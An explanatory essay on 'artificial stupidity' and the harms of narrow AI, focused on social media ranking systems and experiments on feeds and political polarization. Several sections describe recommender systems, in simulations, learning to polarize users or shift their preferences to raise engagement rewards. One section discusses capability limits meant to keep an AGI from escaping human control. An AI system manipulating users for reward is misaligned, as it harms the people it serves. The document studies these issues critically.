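# Artificial stupidity: the harms of narrow AI and how they differ from a risk to the human species

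## What is artificial stupidity?

Artificial stupidity is a name for the danger from machines that have power over things they don't understand. For example, a program ranks the news that millions of people read, or scores a loan application, without understanding what news or debt is, and people act on its output anyway. Writers who use the phrase this way usually contrast this danger with the fear that machines will become far more intelligent than people and escape their control. The phrase also has older meanings. Game designers use it for the mistakes they build into computer opponents, and two safety researchers used it for limits that engineers could place on an AI so that it never surpasses its makers.

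### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI can perform only one kind of task. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, but it could do nothing except play Go. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Alan Bundy pointed out that a person even had to move the pieces for it.

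General-purpose AI can do many kinds of tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each one. ChatGPT, a familiar example, runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it. The same model can draft a letter, write software or explain a tax form.

A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. None exists, but in *Artificial Stupidity* the literary scholar Michael Falk suggests a fictional example, Frankenstein's monster. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, the monster goes from total ignorance to a high level of literacy within months and outwits the cleverest human in the story.

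The range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless at everything else, while a general-purpose model can attempt almost any written task but still does some of them badly. Much of the safety literature instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. This definition sets a standard of performance, which the term "general-purpose" does not.

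An existential risk, or species-level risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that kills many people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild is not existential.

### Mistakes on purpose

The idea of a machine that errs deliberately goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could identify the computer by its perfect arithmetic. Turing replied that a machine built for the test would give some wrong answers, in a pattern meant to confuse the interrogator.

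Programmers took the advice. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, began in the early 1990s, and The Economist used the phrase "artificial stupidity" for an early winner that made typing errors on purpose. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a later chatbot, Eugene Goostman, whose makers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with shaky English. Judges forgave the boy's mistakes and gaps in knowledge, and a third of them took the program for a human. Google used a milder version of the trick in 2018, when it demonstrated a telephone assistant that said "uh" while booking an appointment, although the booking did not require it.

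Games have relied on the technique for even longer. In 1963 a high-school student named Jeff Mattox built a tic-tac-toe machine out of hundreds of telephone relays. Because competent play always ends in a dull draw, he had the machine make an occasional wrong move and lose about every eighth game, according to The Strong National Museum of Play's *To err is human, to forgive divine*. Video games have the same problem. The programmer Mick West observed in Gamasutra's *Bonus Feature* (2009) that in many genres a perfect opponent is trivial to write, while a believable one takes more work. Lars Lidén, who wrote an article titled "Artificial Stupidity," advised designers to make enemies miss with their first shot, so that the player learns where the attack is coming from, and to let only two of a crowd of enemies attack at a time, so that the player feels powerful.

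Some game developers use the phrase in the opposite sense, to mean an unintended blunder. *Game AI Pro* uses it for choosing an action that looks obviously wrong, and advises developers to avoid this at all costs.

Most of this is harmless, but one of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's examples is less so. A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that won the Loebner Prize three times, had no knowledge of the world and could not reason. It had only a very long list of canned replies. Its inventor described it as a machine "designed to formulate answers that will keep you talking". By that measure, a reply succeeds if the person keeps talking, whether or not it is true or useful.

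### Limits as a safety measure

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use a trick from game design as a safeguard. They observed that AI tends to pass quickly from human-level to superhuman performance, as it had in Go within a few months. A machine with general intelligence might do the same in every field, become a superintelligence and escape human control. They proposed keeping such a machine at or below the level of an average person by restricting its hardware and copying some human biases into its software.

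Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, advised against giving an AGI more than 10 Gb of storage, since that is roughly enough for a compressed copy of English Wikipedia, which the AGI could then consult at any time. They also proposed a very small working memory, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Finally, they proposed artificial delays to match the tenth of a second that a brain may need to take in a complex image.

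The two researchers recognized many of the proposal's weaknesses. A machine that runs no faster than a person may still reason better than one. It might also buy extra computing power online, so the hardware limits work only if other limits in the software hold. Even a cap on operations per second gives no guarantee, because evolution did not necessarily make the brain efficient, and a better-designed program could do more with the same number of operations. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) treats the proposal as one of the paradigms of AI safety, but the industry has built larger systems instead, and today's largest language models exceed the proposed storage limit many times over.

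In this usage, stupidity is a way to limit machines that can do too much, whereas more recent critics see stupidity as the problem.

### "They've already taken over the world"

Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in 2015. Domingos answered people who feared that machines would become smart enough to seize control: "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Domingos's department, UW CSE, repeated the line in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*.

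"Taken over" is a joke, but it is also partly literal. Domingos told Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, that machine learning, the technique by which programs improve from data, already determined the results of a web search, the products on Amazon, the films on Netflix and the posts on Facebook and Twitter. Companies had handed over these small decisions one at a time, without any machine seizing control.

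Domingos explained the "too stupid" half to Kwang (2018) in *A world ruled by robots?*, saying that people increasingly put AI in control of important things and that the machines lack common sense, make mistakes and take instructions too literally. *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, Domingos's essay in Scientific American, uses self-driving cars as an example. A car may mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag, an error no human driver would make. It may also take instructions too literally, so a passenger should think twice before telling it to reach the airport on time at all costs.

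In the same essay, Domingos dismisses the idea that machines might enslave or exterminate people. He argues that AI systems have no will of their own, and that people set their goals, impose constraints such as the rules of the road, and check the results.

This reassurance is hard to reconcile with the complaint that machines are too literal-minded. If a system delivers what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted, it is less comforting that people chose the goal. Checking the results helps only where somebody can see them and tell good from bad. A passenger notices a wrong turn on the way to the airport, but it is much harder to notice that a ranking of posts has gone wrong for a whole country, or to say what the right ranking would have been. Domingos's remark supports only his claim about the present problem, and he may be right about that but wrong about the remote one.

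### Stupidity of judgement

A machine that can beat a world champion or sort photographs better than most people can still be stupid. Falk explains how by using Immanuel Kant's distinction between two kinds of stupidity. Stupidity of understanding means lacking the concepts a situation calls for, which learning can fix, while stupidity of judgement means having the concepts but misapplying them. Falk's example of the second kind is Facebook's face-recognition software, which has picked out a "face" that was a picture on somebody's T-shirt. The software had an adequate model of what faces look like but could not tell that the model did not apply in this case.

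Falk illustrates the idea with GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a major contest in 2014. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses, and GoogLeNet met this standard for 93.33 per cent of 150,000 pictures it had never processed before. Its designers had given it 1,000 categories but none for "something else", so it assigned every picture to one of the 1,000. Researchers have found that they can fool programs of this type by pasting part of one picture into another, rotating an object, or altering a few pixels too slightly for the human eye to see. A fooled program still returns one of its labels, with as much confidence as before.

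More training may not help. Training supplies concepts, and on Kant's account, having more concepts creates more opportunities to misapply one. Falk cites the design theorist Don Norman's point that experts make especially dangerous mistakes because their diagnoses sound intelligent even when they are wrong. Similarly, when a program is right nineteen times out of twenty, the people around it have little reason to look closely at the twentieth case.

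Some philosophers would object to the idea that machines make judgements. Brian Cantwell Smith holds that a computer only "reckons": it maps an arrangement of pixels to a number, and a human reads the number as "koala". Falk concedes that this is a powerful objection, but answers that it challenges only the idea that computers have humanlike intelligence, and that they can still behave stupidly. That answer seems enough for the present purpose, because a traveller whom an airport camera confuses with somebody else faces the same difficulty whether the software judged or reckoned.

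Falk's other theme is what such machines do to the people who depend on them, and the examples come from literature. In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, the knight of justice has an iron servant, Talus, who thrashes lawbreakers, never disobeys, and has no sense of mercy. At one point the knight has to stop him from wiping out the inhabitants of a kingdom. Over time the knight grows lazy, leaves the ugly work to Talus, and eventually sends him out unsupervised. In a story by E.T.A. Hoffmann, a student falls in love with a clockwork woman largely because she listens for hours and never contradicts him. These stories are good guides to how delegation and flattery affect people, but they are not evidence of how often real software does damage, or to whom, which Falk does not try to measure.

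### The claim, and what has changed since

The artist Hito Steyerl gives a small, real example in *Data Streams*, a conversation with Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. They talked the day before the 2016 US presidential election, when Steyerl's inbox was filling with emails from the Trump campaign, even though Steyerl could not vote in the United States. In the passage that appears in e-flux's *Hito Steyerl and Kate Crawford on stupid AI*, Steyerl guesses that some program had combined a recent trip to Florida with the first name Hito and concluded that Steyerl was a Latino man who could vote there. Steyerl found this funny, and preferable to accurate tracking. Crawford replied that for other people the same sort of error can mean being denied housing, credit or release from jail.

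The following sections test a claim drawn from Domingos, Falk and others like them, that the harms of limited machines are serious, are happening now, and do not threaten the human species. Bundy states the last part outright, writing that dumb machines endanger individual humans "but not humanity", though he makes an exception for weapons. Experiments, court records and employment figures can show whether a harm is real and how large it is, but no amount of such evidence can settle whether it could grow until nobody was left to recover from it. That depends on the mechanisms behind the harm and the limits on it.

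When these writers described artificial stupidity, nearly all the AI doing harm was narrow AI, which could do only one thing. In 2026 many of the harms also come from general-purpose systems. An employer can use a language model to sort job applications, and a patient can ask one about a symptom. The model may give a fluent but wrong answer, which is Falk's stupidity of judgement with far more concepts to misapply. Steyerl, in *Medium Hot*, already extends "artificial stupidity" to AI that hallucinates, producing false statements as readily as true ones, and argues that such systems are reshaping society "more by dysfunction than by efficiency".

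So the AI systems in use today are no longer all narrow. In 2015, a critic could argue that the machines causing trouble were no danger to the species because they could only play Go, filter spam or rank posts. Language models are not limited in this way, so anyone who thinks their harms will stay limited needs another reason.

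## How can a system that only ranks posts manipulate people?

The recommender systems behind Facebook, YouTube and TikTok are narrow AI. They choose and order what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react. Unlike a chatbot, a recommender system cannot write a persuasive message. It influences people only by putting some posts ahead of others, which matters because nobody reads everything. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

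### How ranking works

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the ranking process in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A large platform has too many posts to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so a fast, rough program first cuts them to a few hundred candidates.

A slower program then estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each candidate post. It bases these estimates on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly if they have reacted to the same things. The records of these reactions are enormous. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

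Next, the system combines the predictions into a single number. Engineers give each type of reaction a weight, and the system multiplies and adds:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The system makes a few adjustments, such as preventing a single author from filling the screen, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. The user reacts or scrolls past, and the system uses that behaviour in its later predictions. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, which has this form, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

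### How a weight can reverse the order

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would give priority to posts that start conversations. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to report the weights behind the change. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30.

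Suppose the system is ranking two posts for one user, a friend's holiday photo and an attack on a politician. The probabilities below are hypothetical, but the weights in the last row are Facebook's.

| | Holiday photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score if every reaction counts as 1 | 0.225 | 0.11 |
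| Score with Facebook's 2018 weights | 0.45 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, the photo scores much higher than the attack. With Facebook's weights, for the same user and posts, the attack scores (1 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.04) + (30 × 0.02) = 0.85, almost twice as much as the photo. Most of the difference comes from comments. With the other weights at their 2018 values, any comment weight above about 3.3 puts the attack first.

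Facebook also adjusted the total for how close the people interacting were. CNN reported that the company could multiply the total by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If the attack would mostly start arguments between strangers, its score falls to about 0.26 and the photo returns to the top.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that Facebook valued every emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it set the angry face's weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active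 as before. These internal findings, which outsiders cannot check, suggest that by 2020 Facebook was gaining nothing from the extra weight on anger.

In the example above, though, removing the angry reactions would still leave the attack ahead, by 0.65 to 0.45, because of the comments.

### Why platforms measure engagement

Engagement means measurable reactions to content, such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds to engagement, session length and return visits because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers. A company may also want its users to be happy. But a program has to choose which of two posts to show right now, and it can measure clicks within seconds, while it can't measure happiness or next year's revenue in time to guide that choice.

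Engagement is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimizes in place of what its makers or users want. Proxies can fail in crude ways. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous. Narayanan also cites advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success but doesn't count the people who left the page in disgust. Social media companies employ hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan says that little of their knowledge goes into the ranking programs, which mostly look for patterns in behaviour, with the literal-mindedness that Domingos complained about.

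Such failures can happen without greed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed that even a platform trying only to benefit its users could serve them badly if it inferred what they want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

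Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side ("system 1") and a reflective side ("system 2"), and they treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight on to the next one. The reflective side can end the visit only when the impulsive side loses interest.

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still enjoying itself. Each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase the reflective side has had enough, but the impulsive side carries on with probability p after each item. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on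 average, and each item costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

user's benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

For example, let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. If the content has no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items on average and gains 5 units of benefit. If p rises to 0.8, the user looks at 14 items and gains only 1 unit. At p = 5/6, the user looks at 15 items and gains nothing. If p rises further, the reflective side decides not to visit, and session length drops to zero. A platform that maximizes session length will therefore choose p = 5/6, which leaves the user with no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary.

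The platform could also have reached 15 items by holding the reflective side's interest for longer. If p is zero and q rises to 14/15, the average session is again 15 items, but the benefit is 7.5. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these it has achieved. Engagement is sometimes a useful guide, since some changes make content both more valuable and more moreish, and engagement and benefit then rise together for a while before diverging.

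This is a theoretical model, so it cannot show how many real sessions are of the wasteful type. It may also understate the harm, because it assumes that users accurately foresee how much they will benefit and stay away if they expect to be worse off. People who misjudge this could end up worse off than if they had never opened the app.

### Exploiting tastes, changing tastes and gaming the ranking

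The users in this model have fixed tastes, and the platform exploits an impulse they already have. A platform might also change users' tastes. A person with little interest in politics might see so much of it that they come to want more, and engagement figures would not reveal the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

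Outsiders can also deceive the ranking system into showing a post to more people. Until 2020 Facebook counted a comment of "yes" or a single full stop as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push a post up the feed. Coordinated accounts can do this on a large scale, and allegations that this had happened on TikTok preceded the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election.

Publishers and politicians can adapt to a ranking without any fake accounts. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Hagey and Horwitz also describe an internal Facebook report in which a Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their tone, but the estimate suggests that a ranking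 system can affect what people write as well as what they read.

### Is it manipulation?

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they are based on four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. A ranker rewarded for users' reactions therefore has an incentive to show whatever posts get the most reactions. Companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their systems had learned to favour such posts, although users' own choices may be part of the reason this was needed.

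Intent is harder to establish. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which does not imply that it has a mind. A ranker that only predicts the next click hardly qualifies, but one trained to maximize engagement over months might. Researchers have not agreed on how to detect such planning. One proposal is to test whether the system would behave differently if its actions affected people differently.

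Covertness means that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Most users know that software orders their feed, but have little idea how. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted emoji reactions "a little more than likes", when it actually weighted them five times as much. Merrill and Oremus note that Mark Zuckerberg encouraged users to click the angry face on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show them similar posts more often.

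Judging whether a recommender harmed someone requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and it is not obvious what feed the person would have seen instead. It could be one that shows posts in chronological order, one that shows them at random, or a competitor's feed. People also disagree about which changes are bad. If a feed makes somebody much more political, one observer may think the person has become better informed, while another may think they have become a radical.

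A typical ranker therefore has the incentive to manipulate, usually works covertly, and harms at least some users on some reasonable comparisons. The main dispute is about intent. Manipulation requires no intent if it means influence that is covert or bypasses a person's judgement. In the numerical example above, the last five items of the longest session come entirely from impulses that act before judgement can. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a manipulator with a plan could reply that the ranker is only badly designed software. That would not excuse the company, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible either way.

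### Do rankers make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system trained to maximize clicks may learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. For this to happen, some people must be easier to predict than others, recommendations must be able to make the less predictable people more predictable, and training must reward the system for doing so.

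In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the training process using a toy news site. Seeing an article on a topic always made a user more interested in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The recommender was trained only to predict the next click, so its training did not reward planning ahead. The researchers then trained 20 recommenders side by side and periodically replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further.

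The drift was built into the experiment, which showed only that selection could increase it. But real companies also test many versions of their systems and keep the ones that perform best, so they might end up selecting for influence over their users even if nobody designed the system to optimize for anything beyond the next click.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a recommender with a longer time horizon. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The researchers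 also included a backlash effect, based on studies of real social media users, in which articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles.

The recommender learned to exploit the backlash. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they already liked because it could not polarize them. A much simpler strategy that was not designed to polarize anyone earned similar rewards, but the recommender kept learning the polarizing one when the researchers repeated the training.

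The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, tested the role of predictability with simulated users who behaved less randomly when they had certain tastes. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. A long-sighted recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, moved nearly all of them to the same tastes. A short-sighted one did this too, but much less. The long-sighted recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the long-sighted recommender got −0.08, which meant it gave users nothing of value by those standards, while the short-sighted one got 1.99.

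In the same study, penalizing the long-sighted recommender for changing people's tastes was a partial remedy. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score measured by people's original tastes rose to 6.21.

All three simulations support Russell's reasoning that a system can learn to influence users, without any understanding of politics or people, if doing so increases its reward. But in each case the researchers assumed that recommendations would change people and specified how, so the simulations cannot show that real users are this easy to influence. Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

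Nobody has shown that a live platform's ranker learned to make its users more predictable. Outsiders would find this hard to show, because companies keep their systems private and have little reason to help with research that could embarrass them. Even Twitter's release of its recommendation code left out the trained model that makes the predictions.

There is also some evidence against the idea that feeds have already made people's behaviour easy to predict. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with less than 1 per cent of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5 per cent. After a decade of algorithmic feeds, individuals are still very hard to predict. This does not refute Russell, since the rate might have been even lower if feeds had not influenced users, and a small shift across a billion users could matter a great deal.

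### An experiment with real readers

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with real people instead of simulated ones, described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, which first appeared in 2025. They recruited Americans online and showed them lists of ten news articles about the same event, with two articles from each of five positions between the far left and the far right. Participants had to click on one article, and then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

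The researchers first showed 432 people lists of articles in random order to learn how they behaved. An article was about 9 per cent more likely to get a click for each place higher on the list. People preferred articles from their own side. About half of those with the strongest views liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists.

Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed as participants clicked. Some were ranked only by everyone's clicks. On the others, a like or share counted as much as 100 extra clicks, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings, each based only on their own group's behaviour.

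On the lists that rewarded engagement, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. For right-wing participants, far-right articles had an average position of 3.2 on these lists, compared with 7.7 on the lists that only counted clicks.

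This experiment is better evidence than a simulation because D'Ignazi and colleagues did not have to assume how readers would respond. But the increase in extreme reading was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between what the two sides read did not grow for gender policies. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of rewarding likes and shares from the effect of splitting people into groups, because it changed both at once. The researchers' simulations suggest that the splitting mattered more. Participants knew they were in a study and had to choose an article, so they may behave differently on their own phones.

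The experiment measured clicks, not opinions, so only field experiments on real platforms can show whether such a feed changes anyone's politics. But the program was far simpler than anything Russell had in mind. It only added up clicks, likes and shares, without predicting what anyone would do or planning ahead. The people with the strongest views supplied more of the likes and shares, so the program moved their favourite articles up the list for everyone on their side.

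## Do social media feeds change political views?

Several research teams have changed what people see on social media and then surveyed them about politics. Most were looking for effects on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. This is different from disagreement about policy, because two people with similar opinions can still despise each other's party.

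Researchers usually measure the gap with a "feeling thermometer". Participants rate the supporters of each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and researchers subtract one rating from the other. Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, which was about the average among Americans surveyed for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Some scholars link this hostility to weaker support for democratic norms and to political violence, while others have found little evidence for either link.

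### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments with users who had agreed to take part. The company could reject a research question only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Three of the experiments tested popular explanations of how feeds polarize people.

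One possible explanation is that feeds change political views through the way they rank posts. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020. Some users were given a feed that showed the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their affective polarization, positions on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

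Another proposed explanation is viral sharing. For three months, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. They saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They did not become less polarized, but they knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) adds that the loss of knowledge may not generalize to all users.

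The best-known explanation is the echo chamber, in which people hear only from those who agree with them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) began by measuring how common echo chambers are. The median American user got about half of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15 per cent from the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources.

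Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 23,377 users. For three months, they pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut these sources from 54 to 36 per cent of what people saw. The group also saw slightly less incivility and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. After the election, the researchers found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03.

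A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, the standard deviation of the thermometer gap was about 35 degrees, so 0.12 standard deviations is about 4 degrees and 0.03 is about 1 degree. If the answers follow a bell curve and 100 people line up from least to most polarized, an increase of 0.03 standard deviations moves the person in the middle up about one place, and an increase of 0.12 moves them up about five.

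These large experiments are good evidence that such changes to a feed do little to people's attitudes within three months. But the treatment in the echo-chamber study was weaker than it sounds. It removed about 50 like-minded posts a day from the average participant's feed. For the median Facebook user, only 7 per cent of content was political. If the same share of the removed posts was political, participants lost three or four like-minded political posts a day. Facebook had also reduced the amount of partisan content on the platform before the experiments began, so there was less left to remove.

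Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it, and they warn that an increase might have a larger effect. Their participants had also been using Facebook before the study, many of them for years. If the feed had already changed their views, three months of a different feed might not change them back.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that targeted hostile political posts directly, which none of the Meta studies did. The journal Science published the paper in 2025 under a different title. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before it appeared on the screen, so the researchers didn't need the company's permission.

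A large language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of altered feeds. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team did not remove any posts because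 of possible concerns about censorship.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. In short surveys within the feed, anger also fell in the first group and rose in the second, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants had not noticed any change to their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

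Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the national trend. The comparison is a useful guide to their size, but it does not mean that a week of reranking undoes three years of hostility. The researchers took the final measurement a day after the experiment and do not know how long the effect lasted. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics there.

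The study's results also only partly support the idea that rankings based on engagement favour hostility. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A system that rewards engagement would therefore tend to promote political posts in general, including hostile ones. The reranking had no significant effect on how much participants used X or how often they liked or reposted posts, which suggests that the company could show less hostility without losing much business.

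### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X was using in the summer of 2023, whereas the extension tested one that researchers had invented. At the time, X users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and a "For you" feed, in which the algorithm reordered posts and added some from other accounts. The researchers recruited users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

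Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The experiment could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The figures below are percentages of each group.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
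|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved the three opinions by about 5 to 7 percentage points in a conservative direction. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these measures. A small sample does not explain this null result, because it comes from the larger group, with 3,759 people starting on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one.

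Participants who switched the algorithm on also ended up with opinions much like those of people who had used it all along. This would make sense if the algorithm had already influenced the long-term users and the effect lasted after they switched it off.

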